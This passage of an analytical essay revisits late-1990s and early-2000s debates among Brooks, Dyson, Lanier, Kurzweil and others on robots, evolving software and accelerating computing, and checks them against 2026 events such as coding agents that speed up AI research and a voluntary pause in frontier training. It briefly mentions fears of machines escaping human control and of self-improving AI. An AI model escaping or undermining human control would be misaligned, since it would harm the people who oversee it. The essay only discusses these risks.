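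A reader of the essay made a good objection: sceptics had once said that machines could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, but language models did, so perhaps robots could learn dexterity from enough video. Brooks acknowledges in the essay that the success of language models surprised him, and it counts against his 1997 view that intelligence lies in a body's interaction with the world. The reader also noted that no internet-sized collection of data on dexterity exists. This may be a better reason for doubt than Brooks's own, since engineers could still invent a way to record touch.

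Brooks has also moved towards his old opponents. In 1997 he wanted robots to go straight from sensing to action, using layers that people designed. He now criticises current methods that train a single network to do this, and he thinks that people handling objects often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

His other concern is safety. A walking humanoid keeps its balance with powerful motors, and if it falls, its legs can hit someone hard. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so its fall has sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

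Brooks predicts in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects language models to need a lot of added machinery to keep them under control. Some of his complaints about humanoids were already out of date. He wrote that they could not get up after a fall or recharge themselves, but the Chinese companies Unitree and UBTech had shown robots that stood up again and changed their own batteries.

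Brooks knows the field well because he has sold thousands of legless humanoid robots to factories, but he also has a stake in the argument. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why they should fund it if humanoids are about to take over. He quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which many leaders of humanoid companies agree with part of his case, calling their own products overhyped.

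Others are more optimistic. Scientific American reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away. It also reported that most humanoids were still learning from human operators or in simulators. *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026) describes how Tesla has since converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus robot, and says Elon Musk hopes to build a million a year. A factory's capacity reflects expected sales and isn't evidence of what the robots can do. In July 2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter.

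Brooks blames bad forecasts on confusing the speed of research with the speed of adoption. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, he says even software usually takes twenty years or more to spread widely. Chatbots are a large exception, since hundreds of millions of people were using them within three years of ChatGPT's release in 2022. His rule is more plausible for robots, which companies have to manufacture, repair and prove safe.

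### George Dyson's evolving numbers

Brooks used evolution as a guide to design, whereas George Dyson thought evolution might produce machine intelligence without a designer. In July 1997 Edge published excerpts from Dyson's new book under the title *Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of Artificial Life* (Dyson, 1997). He took the main title from an 1863 essay by the English writer Samuel Butler, who had applied Darwin's theory to machines.

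Dyson's best evidence was a set of experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli began in 1953 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on a computer with about five kilobytes of memory. Barricelli set up a ring of 512 cells, each of which was empty or held a number. He filled it at random by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. Rules copied each number to new places in the next generation depending on which other numbers were nearby, so that a number could reproduce only near different ones. Other rules determined what happened when two numbers landed in the same cell.

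Numbers soon formed groups that copied themselves together, and some groups repaired themselves after Barricelli removed digits. Most of the successful new varieties came from groups exchanging numbers, not from random mutation. Single numbers also spread as parasites and stopped evolution until Barricelli changed the rules to slow them down. At other times, one variety took over the whole ring within a few hundred generations. He restarted evolution by using different rules in different regions and swapping segments between rings.

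Barricelli later had numbers encode strategies for a board game called Tac-Tix and let the better players reproduce. He estimated that they would need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours of computing, to play like a human beginner. In 1963 they briefly reached that level, then stopped improving. He blamed limits on computer time and program length. The experiments show that selection can produce cooperation and some skill in a computer. But Barricelli often had to step in, so they are weak evidence for intelligence without design.

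Dyson saw the history of software as the same process on a larger scale. Short instructions had combined into subroutines, then into languages and operating systems, and programs now competed to run on machines across the internet. The intelligence he expected would include people. He told Andrew Leonard, who interviewed him for Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997), that the network would not work for a minute without the people at their desks. Leonard thought the real danger in Dyson's account was that individuals might become less intelligent as the whole became more intelligent.

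Dyson himself raised the obvious objection that people design and copy software. He answered that a program is more like DNA than like a whole organism, and DNA also needs a host to copy it. This addresses the copying but not the design, because mutations in DNA occur without regard to what the organism needs, whereas a programmer usually changes a program to make it do something. In *CODE*, a 1998 dialogue with Brockman, Dyson called the analogy with organisms "highly tenuous". In a 2012 *Wired* interview, he told Kelly that digital organisms were not necessarily any more alive than a phone book.

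Companies designed today's language models and trained them in data centres, so the models did not evolve unplanned across the network. Dyson was closer to the truth when he wrote that all intelligence is collective, because the models learned from text that huge numbers of people had put online for other reasons.

### In praise of lousy code

In 2000, Lanier complained about bad software and about colleagues who hoped it would improve itself by evolving. Dyson replied that bad software was an advantage. "Let us praise sloppy instructions", he wrote, in a passage that McCarty (2000) copied to a mailing list for humanities scholars. He thought "lousy code" was bringing the digital world to life, and that perfect programs would leave it predictable and dead.

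He expected all this old and faulty code to push software towards a method that cells use. A computer normally fetches an item from a numbered location, so one wrong digit brings back the wrong item. A molecule in a cell finds its partner by matching its shape, wherever the partner is, and an imperfect match may be enough.

Dyson supported this with a paper by John von Neumann on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Dyson claimed that it made no difference whether the faults were in the hardware or the code. Von Neumann's method used many copies of a part and took the majority result, which works only if the copies mostly fail at different times. Every copy of a faulty program makes the same mistake. Even separately written programs can fail together, as the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 when they tested 27 versions of one program.

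Better evidence came from the ecologist Thomas Ray, whom Dyson did not mention in the passage. In 1990 Ray released a short self-copying program into a simulated computer called Tierra, where programs found each other by matching patterns. Random changes produced parasites that used other programs' copying instructions, and then hosts that resisted the parasites. But Ray had designed Tierra's language so that programs could survive many mutations. The kind of ordinary software Lanier complained about had no such protection, and a random change was far more likely to break it than to improve it.

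## Evidence from trends: Ray Kurzweil and Jaron Lanier on thinking machines and their dangers

Lanier doubted that computers would soon overtake people, mainly because of the faulty software that Dyson praised. In *One Half a Manifesto*, he attacked six beliefs he found among his colleagues, which he called cybernetic totalism. The first four are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that something like Darwin's theory is the best account of all creativity and culture. The fifth is that Moore's law will make information systems better as well as faster, and the sixth is that computers will soon master living and non-living matter and overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

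Lanier thought the sixth belief followed from ideas that Dennett and Dawkins had stated most sharply, and he wondered whether they accepted it. Dennett rejected at least part of it. According to Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, Dennett dismissed the hope of soon becoming immortal through cell repair as a fantasy that underestimates how complex life is. A person can therefore believe brains are a kind of computer without expecting a transformation in 2020. Lanier's case against the sixth belief is mostly about software, and he said readers could judge it separately.

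### Faster computers and slow software

Before computers can design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process, and Lanier saw no sign that people could write it. Some of his colleagues hoped that programs would evolve the ability instead. He replied that a decade of experiments with evolving software had produced some impressive results but nothing that improved software in general. He also noticed that the parts of a system that change quickly tend to change only in small ways. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

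Lanier thought ordinary software grew slower and more bloated as hardware improved. He blamed much of this on brittleness. A small fault can stop a whole program, so software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". Large programs also contain old code written for other purposes, and making the pieces work together takes more effort as the program grows. Lanier had hated the operating system Unix in the 1970s, and in 2000 he found investors excited about Linux, which he regarded as Unix under a new name. He thought Moore's law made the problem worse, because companies hurried to release software for each new generation of chips and programmers had no time to make things easier for those who came after them.

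The work required for some tasks also grows faster than hardware speed. A program that compares every item in a list with every other item makes about half a million comparisons for a thousand items and about two million for two thousand. A computer a hundred times as fast can handle a list only ten times as long in the same time. If each extra item doubles the work, as it does when a program tries every combination, the faster computer can handle only six more items. Many everyday tasks need much less computation, though. For example, sorting a list twice as long takes only slightly more than twice the time.

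Lanier's favourite example was his laptop. Around 1990, a program took about an hour to read all his files and build a searchable index. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop, he had to leave his indexing program running overnight. At one doubling every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years. If "overnight" means eight hours, the work had therefore grown about 800-fold. That would require 800 times as much text if the work grew in proportion to the amount of text, but only 28 times as much if it grew with the square of that amount. Lanier did not say how much more text he had, but he did say that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks. The processor may therefore have spent much of the night waiting, in which case the work grew less.

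The example is weak evidence that software had become worse. If the disk had kept up, the new laptop could have indexed the files of 1990 in about 36 seconds. Kurzweil similarly argued in *One Half of an Argument* that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more. He invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer.

Kurzweil also denied that complicated software had to be fragile, citing programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. Lanier had partly allowed for such programs by saying that people could come close to making complex software reliable, but only at great expense.

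Lanier expected the next half century of software to go much like the last, but computers now do part of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and passed 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Lanier was wrong to think that people could not start such a process. He might recognise the remaining difficulty, since code that runs finished models has to fit into a large existing system.

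### Kurzweil's dates and sums

Kurzweil complained that Lanier had misstated his predicted dates. In July 2001 he said that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain by 2020, that the software for human-level intelligence would take until around 2030, and that the Singularity might come in 2040 or 2050.

In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second. He had forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2020. That year Nvidia sold a graphics card for $699 that performed about 30 trillion calculations a second, so $1,000 bought nearly 500 times less. The shortfall is about a hundredfold if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. The shortfall mattered less than he might have expected, because companies train and run language models in data centres and spread the cost over many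 users.

Kurzweil multiplied his figure for one brain by ten billion people, rounded up from the six billion then alive, and put all of humanity at about 10²⁶ calculations a second. He said that machines had a millionth of that in total. Closing a millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings, so at one doubling a year, the rate he gave for computing power, machines would have caught up in about 2021. But he expected them to catch up around 2030, which implies a doubling every 17 or 18 months, and he did not explain the difference.

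An error of this size does little damage to his argument. Even if he had underestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold, yearly doubling would make up for it in ten years, so his hardware dates would slip by only a decade. But faster hardware would not help if nobody knew what program to run on it.

For that reason, his figures on software matter more. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He said that three or four of his employees could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. Doubling every six years gives an 18-fold gain over 25 years, which fits his example reasonably well. Over 30 years it gives only a 32-fold gain, while computing power that doubles every year grows about a billionfold. His forecast for 2030 therefore depends on finding a way to make machines intelligent without programmers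 writing out the intelligence by hand.

### Copying the brain

Kurzweil proposed copying the brain's methods. Brain scans were becoming more detailed, and researchers were building mathematical models of neurons and whole brain regions. He expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When Watts used these models to process sound before it reached a speech recogniser, the system could pick out one speaker from background noise, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil thought a simpler program could replace a cluster of neurons if it did the same job, so engineers would not have to copy every neuron.

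He combined this with self-organising methods such as neural networks, which he thought would let a system become more complex without becoming brittle. A machine would still need an education, but it could get through twenty years of schooling in a few weeks or days and then pass what it had learned to other machines.

The self-organising part of this plan has worked much better than the copying. Language models are neural networks, but their designers took little from maps of the brain. In 2024 researchers completed a map of the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Kurzweil had said that copying the brain was not the only route, so he deserves some credit. He was also right that machines can share what they learn, since a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. He was largely right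 about brittleness too. A language model can usually handle a misspelled question, though it may present a false answer as certain.

Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulty of today's work. He recalled biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not believe that anyone would finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace, the work would have taken ten thousand years. If the amount transcribed doubled every year, it would be finished in the fourteenth year, and scientists did announce a working draft in June 2000. The comparison supports his case less than he thought, because the biochemists already knew how to read DNA and needed only to do it faster, while nobody in 2001 knew how to build a general intelligence.

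### Trends and milestones

Kurzweil based all his dates on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that each stage of a technology helps people to build the next. Early computer designers, for example, drew their circuits on paper, while later ones used computers. He counted five successive computing technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each had improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off as it reached its limits, by which time engineers had a strong reason to look for a replacement. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits.

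Kurzweil extended the same pattern to the whole history of life and technology. He thought the rate of progress doubled every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil had simply chosen points that fit his curves. A pessimist could trace a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failures on Mars, and conclude that space exploration was coming to an end. Lanier accepted that exponential trends exist but thought they run into limits or give way to other trends. He suggested that if dinosaurs had debated their own growth, a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

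Kurzweil answered that being bigger doesn't always help an animal, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage, and that his graphs became clearer as he added more machines. This defends the computing graphs well, because anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it ran. It does not work for the history of life, which has no agreed unit of progress, so the curve depends on which events someone includes.

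Two people replied to the talk itself, in Sawyer and McCarthy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2002). John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", chose different milestones and denied that progress was accelerating at all. At the start of the nineteenth century, crossing North America by land took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railway. The same century brought the telegraph, anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease and electric light. McCarthy thought people would find it much harder to go a month without nineteenth-century inventions than without twentieth-century ones.

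McCarthy had no doubt that human-level AI would come and transform society, but he objected to putting a date on it. He said it required fundamental new ideas, which might take five years or 500, although he doubted it would take 500. Two years later, in slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) said that neither computers a thousand times faster nor bigger neural nets would be enough. Bigger networks have since achieved far more than he expected. New ideas helped too, including the network design behind most language models, which dates from 2017.

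Kurzweil has hardly changed his predicted date. In a later statement reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he expects artificial general intelligence by 2029. That forecast is still unresolved, and it looks much less eccentric than it did in 2001.

### Rich people and bad software

Lanier thought colleagues such as Joy, who feared machines escaping control and diseases that one person could engineer, were afraid of the wrong thing. He feared a growing gulf between the very rich and everyone else. Computers already let people make a fortune in months instead of decades. In twenty or thirty years, he thought, the richest might be able to buy more intelligent children or something close to immortality, until they were hardly the same species as other people.

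Lanier argued that the effects of genetic engineering would also depend on the quality of software. A scientist may be able to make almost any change to DNA, but if software stayed bad, designing a particular change and checking it for side effects would remain difficult, so only the rich could afford the results. Good software would make long life cheap, but it would do the same for the weapons that Joy feared. Lanier concluded that the software faults that drive computer users crazy are "the best insurance our species has".

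Lanier did not discuss some limits to the protection that bad software might offer. A doctor who alters a patient's genes has to avoid harmful side effects, while somebody who wants to cause an epidemic does not, so bad software may hold back the doctor more than the attacker. Software faults also give intruders a way into computers. If AI becomes good at finding and removing those faults, any protection they did offer may not last.

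Kurzweil replied that the prices of these technologies would fall so quickly that they would become almost free, as information on the web already had. He has a point, since anyone with an internet connection can now use a capable chatbot for free. But Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. Falling prices will not close Lanier's gulf if the people who can pay first gain a lasting advantage.

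### Responsibility and stopping

In a passage that McCarty copied to his mailing list, Dennett asked whether Lanier's complaint was that the cybernetic totalists were pursuing something impossible, or that people should refuse to follow them because they might succeed. He suggested that the best reading of the manifesto was that the totalists would fail but might create something else that was evil. He was harsh about the rest of it, and Du Pasquier quotes him telling Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism".

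Dennett's suggestion fits what Lanier wrote about credit ratings. Americans sometimes borrow money they do not need because credit-rating programs reward it. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. Lanier pointed out that a machine could pass because it had become more intelligent or because the person had become less so. He thought people who adapted to stupid programs were already letting machines pass in the second way. This complaint does not depend on whether machines ever become intelligent, so the progress of AI since 2000 does not refute it.

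Lanier's larger worry was that people who call machines autonomous excuse themselves from responsibility for what the machines do. He even said there is "no difference" between the two. That is too strong, since a dog acts on its own and its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. But he was right that particular people decide to build and release these systems. The journalist Forrest Sawyer objected to Kurzweil's talk of destiny for a similar reason, saying that decisions, or the lack of them, would shape the near future.

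Kurzweil said that technology amplifies both creation and destruction. He agreed with Lanier that "our destiny is in our hands", but he counted technology as part of our hands. He did not think anyone could stop it, because advances come from thousands of small steps, each of which is the next version of some company's product. He also argued on moral grounds that nobody could tell people with cancer that research had to end because terrorists might misuse it. He compared ethical disputes to stones in a stream and said they had not delayed any of the new biological technologies for even a week. Biologists had, however, suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 until they agreed on safety rules the following year, although the field grew quickly afterwards.

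Even people who shared Kurzweil's expectations could find this too passive. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wanted to influence the outcome, complained that Kurzweil was interested only in predicting it. He wrote that whenever he raised the idea of steering the Singularity, Kurzweil did not seem to understand.

AI companies now say openly that they want to slow down. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes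 him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

Lanier can cite this as a case of people taking responsibility for what they build. It also shows that a company can delay a step that Kurzweil thought competition would force on it. But Anthropic intends to start training in January, and Amodei's explanation shows how closely he watches his rivals, so a weaker form of Kurzweil's economic argument still holds. Amodei also wants legislation, including what Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Kurzweil did not consider a law that would slow every competitor at once. An American law could slow all American companies, but Amodei estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than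 6 to 12 months.
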